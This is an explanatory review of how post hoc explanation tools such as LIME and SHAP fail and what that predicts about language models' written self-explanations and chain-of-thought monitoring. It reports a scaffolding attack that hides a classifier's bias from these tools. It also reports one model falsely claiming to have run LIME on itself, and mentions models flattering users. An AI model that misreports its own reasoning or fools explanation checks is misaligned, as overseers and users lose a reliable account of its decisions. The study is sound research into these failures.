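# What the failures of post hoc explainability tools predict for language model self-explanations

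## Post hoc explanation tools and the reasons language models write

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's decision, produced after the model is finished and without changing it. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Both run the model on altered copies of an input, without examining its internals, and record how the output changes. From this they produce a short list of the features that mattered for one decision. Over the following decade, researchers found that these lists can be unstable, contradict one another and hide deliberate bias, and that people trust them more than they should.

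Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can give another kind of explanation by writing out reasons for their own answers in ordinary prose. People read those reasons when deciding whether to accept an answer, and developers use automated monitors to check them for signs of misbehaviour. How well the older tools' failures predict the failures of written reasons depends on how each kind of explanation is produced.

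### Why people wanted explanations

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as patients with and without flu. The most accurate classifiers often combine so many internal numbers that nobody can tell from them why a particular patient was classified as having flu. Engineers call such a model a black box. Some models are also black boxes because the companies that own them keep their workings secret. Doctors and judges who consult these systems, and regulators who must approve them, still need a way to catch errors and discrimination.

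*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, examined a classifier that separates online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed it relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, so its test accuracy was no guide to its performance on posts from elsewhere.

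Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the category the model had to predict. A developer would have had great trouble noticing this from the predictions and raw data alone, but would have seen it at once in a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top.

LIME's explanations of individual predictions were meant to help a doctor decide whether to act on a particular diagnosis. To help a hospital decide whether to install the model at all, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed reading a small, varied selection of these explanations side by side.

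### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is based on the idea that a model may be very complicated as a whole but still behave simply near a single input, just as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

To explain a prediction about one of the newsgroup posts, LIME first represents the post as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. It then makes altered copies, called perturbations, by switching randomly chosen ones to zeros, which deletes those words. (For a photograph, the units are patches of similar pixels, and a zero greys out the patch.) LIME runs the black box on thousands of these copies and records each output. It then fits a linear model, a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, to the outputs, counting copies more heavily if they keep more of the post. The weights in this sum are the explanation. A large weight on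 "Posting" means that copies containing the word got a higher atheism score than copies without it.

In symbols, and in the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

- x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and x′ is a perturbation of it. The sum Σ runs over all the perturbations.
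- f is the black box, and f(x′) is its output for the perturbation.
- g is the candidate explanation, and g(x′) is its output for the same perturbation. The squared bracket therefore measures how badly g imitates f at that point.
- π(x′) is the closeness of x′ to x. Ribeiro and colleagues used exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the user sets. A small σ makes LIME ignore all but the nearest copies.
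- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with a nonzero weight. It keeps the explanation short enough to read.

In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the number of features in advance, used Lasso (a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero) to choose the features, and then fitted their weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 perturbations, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a large random forest. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

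LIME has two limits, both of which its inventors acknowledged. First, it can explain a prediction only in terms of the features its user chooses. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the sepia is not in any one patch. Second, if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it well. This second problem can at least be detected, because the leftover error measures how poorly g imitates f, and LIME can report that number along with the explanation.

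### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for a given input and its average output. SHAP starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of each change usually depends on the order, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orderings.

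An invented loan model with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose a quarter of all applicants fall into each cell, and the model gives these approval scores:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The applicant has a high income and low debt, and scores 0.90. If we know nothing about the applicant, the best guess of the score is the average of all four cells, 0.40, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. If we know only that income is high, the best guess is the average of the top row, 0.70. If we know only that debt is low, it is the average of the left column, 0.50.

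If income comes first, it moves the guess from 0.40 to 0.70, a gain of 0.30, and debt then adds 0.20. If debt comes first, it adds 0.10, and income then adds 0.40. Averaging the two orderings gives income 0.35 and debt 0.15. The base value plus the two attributions equals 0.90, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

For M features the same average has a closed form. Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution of feature i is then

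φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and the factor in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one has settled how to treat unknown features, no other additive attribution combines local accuracy with two further conditions. A feature absent from the input must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The price is computation. Twenty features already give about a million sets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the average from a sample.

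One such version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different closeness function. In the loan example, suppose LIME works from the same four expected predictions (0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40) and gives the full input a weight of 1, each input with one feature missing a weight of 0.5, and the empty input a weight of 0.25. Its best linear fit then assigns about 0.37 to income and 0.17 to debt, and predicts 0.89 for the full input, where the model's output is 0.90. Kernel SHAP gives the full and empty inputs infinite weight, which forces the fit through 0.90 and 0.40 and produces the earlier values of 0.35 for income and 0.15 for debt. The two methods assign different numbers to the same features using the same four predictions, and neither has made an error.

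Neither set shows much about the model's rule, either. In the table, low debt is worth 0.40 to an applicant with a high income and nothing to one with a low income, but an attribution of 0.15 doesn't show that difference. Compressing a rule into a few numbers loses this kind of detail, which affects what one can fairly expect from any explanation.

Both tools also need to run the model with a feature "missing", but most models can't take a blank as input. Kernel SHAP replaces the missing feature with values from a background sample of other inputs. When features are correlated, this can produce very implausible applicants. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike those the model receives in real use. A scaffolding attack exploits this by making a biased classifier appear unbiased on the inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe it.

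LIME and SHAP don't require access to a model's internals, but gradient-based attribution does. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to produce saliency maps, which score each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would change the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented Integrated Gradients, which adds up such gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

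### The reasons language models write

A rationale is any text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. Some rationales, called reasoning traces or chains of thought, come before the answer. For example, a model working on a word problem may write that John had five apples and gave two away, so he has three left, before it answers "three". Other rationales, called after-the-answer explanations, come after the answer, usually because someone asked for them.

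Rationales need not look like arguments. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes models that name the most important words in a product review, or that predict how a changed review would have changed the answer. The list of important words closely resembles LIME's output, but the model generates it like any other text, without the perturbation and regression that LIME uses.

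What an overseer reads can differ from what the model wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material by its distance from the model's computation. The activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it runs, are closest. The raw reasoning trace is next, followed by a processed trace that the provider has summarised or filtered, and finally the explanation that a user sees in an interface or report.

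Outsiders get, at best, the processed trace from the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but many recent models return no reasoning text by default. Some of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and gives a summary only to developers who opt in, and Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models on similar terms. Researchers who want the raw trace or the activations must work inside one of these companies or use models with downloadable weights, as Li and colleagues did.

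The difference matters for catching a model's mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor could use to judge how shaky an answer is, and may be more coherent than the original trace. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. Both can be true, because a summary can keep every key idea and still lose the hesitation. Li and colleagues did not measure how often providers' summaries distort the trace, so for now their point is a reason to read results carefully. Findings about raw traces may not hold for the summaries that customers read, and findings about explanations written after the answer need further evidence before they can be applied to either.

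### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. Agarwal and colleagues later applied both terms to language models' explanations of themselves.

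They illustrate the gap with an imagined medical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin level, and the physician accepts the result because these features make medical sense. But the prediction is actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit and the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the physician has no reason to look further.

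Their example of the reverse is a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A model might produce 120 because it has memorised the fact. "I have memorised it" would then be faithful but useless to the student, who wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A plausible explanation serves better here, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the use. For oversight, faithfulness clearly matters more. LIME's most persuasive example was an implausible explanation. The word "Posting" is not a sensible ground for calling a text atheist, and seeing it in the explanation is how Ribeiro and colleagues found the fault.

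Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a case in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons, a convincing but false one may be the worst outcome.

Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. They can't show whether it matches the model's workings, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions doesn't show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model works.

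They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input where the omission shows, as in the loan example above. One can instead ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. A single rationale, whether misleading or accurate, proves little about rationales in general, so studies need to measure how often rationales are faithful and under what conditions that rate changes.

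### When a failure carries over

LIME and language models can both give different explanations of the same prediction on two runs, but for different reasons. LIME draws its perturbations at random, and its explanations converge when it draws enough of them. A language model normally draws the words of its explanation at random. LIME's instability is therefore weak evidence about how much a language model's rationales will vary between runs, and drawing more perturbations would not make them more consistent.

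Whether a failure of LIME or SHAP should carry over to rationales depends on its cause. If the same cause is present in rationales, they should fail in the same way, and most severely where the cause is strongest. Experiments on language models can prove this prediction wrong. If the cause is absent, rationales may still go wrong in a way that looks similar, but researchers would have to find a separate cause.

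The cause of a failure in post hoc tools gives a first indication of whether language model self-explanations will share it. Random perturbations are part of LIME's procedure, so there is little reason to expect their effects elsewhere. But nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, and this is as much a problem for a paragraph of prose as for a bar chart of weights. Failures caused by readers' habits of trust should carry over most easily, since the same people read both kinds of explanation.

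LIME is a separate program from the model it explains. It follows the same procedure for every model, has no access to the model's internals, and isn't rewarded for explanations that please the reader. A language model's rationale, by contrast, comes from the same network that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't give the network access to its own workings, because it generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no further information about how that process ran. That conclusion seems too quick, because when a network explains its answer afterward in the same conversation, much of what it computed while reading the question is still available to it. Whether the explanation uses those computations needs to be tested.

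Rationales also have a richer vocabulary. A language model can write that a photograph looks old because of its sepia tone, which LIME's patches cannot express. This flexibility also makes a rationale harder to check, because it has no equivalent of the error figure that shows how well LIME's weights imitate the model near the input.

The two kinds of explanation differ most in training. Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it with human feedback, rewarding the responses that raters prefer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this second step amounts to training for plausibility, because a rater can judge whether an explanation is coherent but not whether it is true of the network. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with and flatter their users, which makes their explanations even more acceptable. The argument that raters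 reward plausibility is strong, because they have no other basis for judgment. Faithfulness need not suffer, though, since an explanation can become both more plausible and more faithful, and Agarwal and colleagues themselves present a loss of faithfulness only as a possibility. Training for plausibility should also affect text that raters read more than reasoning traces they never see.

The last difference is timing. LIME runs after a classifier has made its prediction and cannot change it. A language model's reasoning trace comes before the answer and may help produce it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that prompting a model to explain itself can also change how accurate its predictions are. Someone who asks a language model for its reasons may therefore get reasons for an answer it would not otherwise have given.

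## Explanations that change when little else does

A bank that rejects a loan application may have to give the applicant its reasons. Those reasons are of little use if an almost identical applicant would have received different ones. They are also suspect if they change when the bank reruns its explanation tool or retrains its model to the same accuracy. Researchers have found all of these problems in LIME and SHAP, and each has its own cause.

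### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and proposed a measure of how far a tool departs from this. Write e(x) for the list of attributions that the tool produces for input x. The local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x, and the double bars stand for straight-line length. L(x) is therefore the largest change in the explanation, per unit of change in the input, for inputs near x.

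Suppose a bank scales income and debt to run from 0 to 1. One applicant has an income of 0.60 and a debt of 0.30, and another has 0.63 and 0.26, so the distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The model scores them 0.90 and 0.95, against a base value of 0.40. For the first applicant, SHAP attributes 0.35 to income and 0.15 to debt. For the second, it attributes 0.20 to income and 0.35 to debt. The applicants barely differ, but the largest attribution switches from income to debt. The two explanations are 0.25 apart, so the ratio is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. L is therefore at least 5 for the first applicant, and another neighbour might give a higher ratio.

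This could not happen with a simple weighted sum. If the model added half of income and subtracted half of debt, SHAP would give each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its distance from the average. The two applicants' attributions would differ by 0.015 and 0.02, and the ratio would be 0.5. For any weighted sum, the ratio never exceeds the largest weight. In a more complicated model, the effect of each feature varies from input to input, and so do the explanations.

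Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on a linear classifier, using artificial data with two features, and both tools gave stable explanations. When they replaced the classifier with a small neural network, both tools' explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. On images of handwritten digits, noise that hardly affected the predicted probabilities changed LIME's explanations dramatically. Gradient-based methods were generally more stable, but they failed too. For two photographs of a dog that looked the same, the network gave "bull mastiff" probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the saliency maps were very different.

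LIME's explanation can change even when x′ is identical to x, which may account for some of its poor results. When x′ is very close to x, dividing that change by the tiny distance between them makes it look very large.

### The same input explained twice

LIME perturbs inputs at random, so each run fits its linear model to different data. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) points out that the resulting weights can differ in size and even in sign.

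In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and within each region only three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and noted the top three features each time. The lists varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also ranked the features the tree had split on above those that mattered inside the region. In one of these regions, LIME identified the right features when they sampled ten times closer to the point. More perturbations would have made the lists steadier but would not have corrected them, because the samples came from too wide an area.

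LIME was quite repeatable elsewhere. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, it consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" across 100 runs. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and LIME kept selecting the same leading features, including race and age. A user can't tell from a single run whether LIME would select the same features again.

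SHAP's explanations can also vary between runs, because its background sample is usually random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit model confidently turns down. On one run, SHAP's top three reasons are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. On another run, with the same model and application, they are her savings, checking account and credit history. In tests on a large credit dataset, with a background sample of 100 and one type of neural network, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

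The attributions moved very little in these tests. Several features had nearly equal values, so small fluctuations were enough to reorder them. Reporting the values with margins of error would be more honest than listing three reasons, and would make the explanation look much steadier. But people usually get a ranked list, and Alice might spend a year building up her savings because of it.

Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background with a summary made of cluster centres. This made reruns agree far more often, but it did so by changing the quantity SHAP estimated. On the large credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

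### Retrained models

Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated among borrowers, so a model can get much the same information from either. Which one it relies on may depend on random choices during training. Gradient boosting, for example, builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. The feature that happens to be used first absorbs the signal the two share and leaves less for the other to explain. An idealised calculation in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), *The Attribution Impossibility*, predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the first feature will get 5.3 times the attribution of the other. In their experiments with the simplest trees, it appeared only about twice as often, so the formula exaggerates the imbalance. A different random seed can still reverse which feature is favoured.

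Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of features can escape this problem entirely. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the possible trained models one is explaining.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

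When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so the ranking will be unfaithful to one of the models.

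The argument holds as long as two such models exist. Correlation between features makes such pairs hard to avoid. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found the instability in 68% of them. They propose training many models and averaging the SHAP values, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal importance, and reporting those features as tied. When they averaged 25 or more models, the order of two features reversed less than 1% of the time.

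Whether to accept that trade depends on the question. An average over 25 models describes what models of this kind tend to use, but only one model turned Alice down, and an explanation for her should be faithful to that model. Stability matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's system relies on a stand-in for race, since retraining the system next month could reverse the finding.

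Attributions for language models have the same weakness. Bogaert and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, several times on the same news articles with different random settings. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but their explanations could differ even for texts they classified the same way. A simpler logistic regression had no such variation, though it was less accurate. An equivalent test for rationales would compare the reasons each fine-tuned copy wrote.

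### What to expect from rationales

Language models normally draw their words at random, so their rationales should vary between runs. The text can vary even when developers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable word. Servers process several users' requests together, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that this tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Every later word then depends on the new choice.

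Rationales are also likely to be sensitive to wording, because a language model's output is a highly nonlinear function of its prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that deleting a comma can change a model's output, and warn against treating a single run as firm evidence about faithfulness.

Rewording a question may change a model's answer as well as its explanation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased versions of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy changed only modestly, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, in the worst case for more than 23% of questions. If the answer changes, the reasons for it ought to change too, so a test of whether explanations are unstable needs to compare explanations of the same decision.

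### Same records, different prompts

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, come close to such a test. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. The researchers asked three language models to make this decision for pairs of records from ten datasets, and to score how much each field contributed. One prompt simply described the task, a second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples.

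They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of field pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, tau was often between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, two rankings order one in four pairs of fields differently. ChatGPT-5 did better, averaging about 0.6.

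Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement between rankings. Teofili and colleagues set the temperature to zero and repeated every experiment five times, and their measurements varied by less than 5%. The disagreement seems to come from the prompts, but these differed in more than phrasing. Worked examples and instructions to reason may lead a model to compare the records differently, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real change in how the model decided.

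The models' descriptions of their own scoring are harder to excuse. Teofili and colleagues asked each model 20 times what procedure it had used to assign the scores. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb that gave positive scores to fields that differed between the records and negative scores to fields that matched, and it said it had not run LIME in full. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though it had no opportunity to query itself on perturbed records while writing one reply. In several cases it said that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods from one record to the next, including word similarity, word overlap and a variant of LIME or SHAP. Claude's account was the most stable and claimed the least. Its consistency makes it easier to test, but it could still be wrong.

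Teofili and colleagues also ran perturbation-based tools on the same decisions. Removing the fields these tools ranked highest reduced the models' performance more than removing the fields the models themselves ranked highest. This result favours the older tools, but the test gives them an advantage because it alters the input, which is also how they find important fields.

### How much of the change is paraphrase

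A model that cites "investible assets" on one run and "the size of the client's portfolio" on the next has given the same reason twice. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference such rewording makes. In its two tasks, a language model either matches a client to a financial adviser or rates how risky a user's prompt is. Each time, the model also ranks the three factors that most influenced it.

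Positional instability here means the fraction of the three positions whose text changes when someone submits the same input again. When models could name factors in their own words, it averaged 0.929 for matching advisers and 0.858 for rating prompts. When models had to choose from a fixed list of names, it fell to 0.235 and 0.240.

The first of these figures includes changes of wording as well as changes of reason. A model that picked three of the adviser task's 18 client features at random would score 17/18, or 0.944. With the fixed list, the models were much more consistent than that. About three quarters of the measured instability disappeared when they could no longer vary their wording. Paraphrase probably explains most of the drop, but a list of options may also steer a model towards the same few choices. Sorting the free-form reasons into the fixed categories afterwards would separate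 the two effects.

The remaining variation is real but may be mild. Swapping the first and second factors counts as two changed positions out of three, so a swap in about one repeat in three would produce a score of 0.235 without any new factor entering the list. This resembles the reshuffling of near-ties in SHAP. Anyone who relies on the exact order of a model's reasons should ask for them several times, but this matters less to someone who wants only the main considerations. Getting the same ranking each time doesn't prove that it is accurate because, as Pawar and colleagues point out, the model's output may still depend more on other factors.

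### When an explanation should change

In the loan table used earlier to explain SHAP, an applicant with high income and low debt scores 0.90, with 0.35 attributed to income and 0.15 to debt. An applicant with high income and high debt scores 0.50, with 0.25 attributed to income and −0.15 to debt. Suppose their debts are 0.01 apart, on either side of the cut-off. Their explanations differ by √(0.10² + 0.30²), or about 0.32, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 32. That is much worse than the 5 for the earlier pair, but SHAP is right here because the model scores the two applicants very differently, and similar explanations would hide that.

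Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had in mind changes too small to affect the prediction much, but their formula doesn't measure the change in prediction. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. A simplified version divides the change in the explanation by the change in score. This gives 0.32/0.40, or 0.8, for the pair at the cut-off, and a much higher 5 for the earlier, suspicious pair, whose scores differed by only 0.05.

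Even in that case, the change in the explanation might not be a fault, because a network can reach similar scores through different internal computations. The same paper therefore includes a measure that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activations, which only people with access to those activations can compute. The explanation's purpose also matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer looking for bugs may want to see every erratic influence on the output, whereas someone using the model to learn about the world needs the factors it uses consistently.

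The clearest fault in a rationale is a change in what the model reports when nothing relevant in its situation has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive their situation was before and after using a tool that changed only the wording of the context. The average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

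A rationale can also be too stable. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training, and found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The reasoning behind opposite answers was almost as similar (0.784) as the reasoning behind matching answers (0.817), on a scale where texts about unrelated questions scored 0.14. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about a Japanese astronomer when it went along with a document calling him a politician and when it rejected that document.

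These similarity scores probably overstate the problem. Two passages about the same astronomer will resemble each other even if their conclusions differ. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and those phrases may have contained the model's reason for answering differently.

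## Explanations and faithfulness tests that contradict each other

A data scientist who runs LIME and SHAP on the same rejected loan application may get two different lists of reasons. Rerunning the tools or drawing more perturbations won't necessarily make the lists match, because two tools can disagree even when each gives the same result every time. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens and what people do about it.

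### What counts as a disagreement

They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME gives the weights of a linear model and SHAP gives shares of a prediction. The data scientists instead compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

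Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both lists. Suppose one tool's top three features are, in order, income, debt and age, and another's are income, age and years in the current job. The lists share income and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

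Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, and signed rank agreement also requires it to have the same rank in both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user chooses.

All these scores should be compared with chance. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven features share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 for such lists would be no better than chance.

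### How often the tools disagree

Krishna and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They drew enough samples for each tool's output to stabilize, so the random variation described in the previous section explains little of what they found.

For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Random rankings of a typical 44-word text would score about 0.02, so most pairs did only slightly better than chance. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients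 over noisy copies of the input, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (the paper also gives the number as 24). When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, only 7%. In about a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better.

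The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from only the 14 people who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The percentage is therefore imprecise, although the participants' choices in the experiment are consistent with it.

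Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly risky, because it favours the more plausible one. Someone who did so would probably have rejected the explanation that showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

### Why the tools disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider and in what the linear model has to match.

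| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features deleted, with more weight on copies that keep most of them | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features deleted, with more weight on nearly full and nearly empty copies | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature deleted at a time | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every feature | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
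| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

(The eighth method, C-LIME, adds noise as SmoothGrad does but matches outputs.)

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct about what they measure. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.01 for every thousand dollars of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the gradient is zero because a small raise or pay cut wouldn't change her score, so a gradient method would rate income as irrelevant. A method that sets her income to zero would rate it as decisive, because her score would fall by 0.50.

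Han and colleagues' account also predicts which tools will agree. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both add noise, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both scale the input. On the defendants' data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between the pairs.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be best everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error of any linear model over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits the black box in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the black box is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can work everywhere. The proof shows that searching for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies where it must hold. It doesn't show that explanations fail in practice, because the other neighbourhood may be one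 that no user cares about.

Developers can also remove much of the conflict by changing the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks both to be accurate and to make the plain gradient agree with Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in the training. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The training probably works by making the network closer to linear around each input, so the choice of neighbourhood matters less. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. This training also does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

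### What this predicts for rationales

A language model normally gives one rationale for an answer, so its user sees no conflicting explanations. But the cause of such conflicts remains, because there is still more than one way to define what drove the answer. Anyone checking whether the rationale is faithful has to choose a test. Nobody has the model's true reasons, so each test must measure a substitute, such as whether the answer changes after an edit. If different tests use different substitutes, the disagreement should reappear among the tests.

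*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that faithfulness tests could also contradict one another when applied to feature attributions, an older kind of explanation. It proposed ranking the tests by diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. Researchers can estimate this by pairing real explanations with random ones, but a test that scores the real ones higher may still misjudge which of two reasonable explanations is more faithful.

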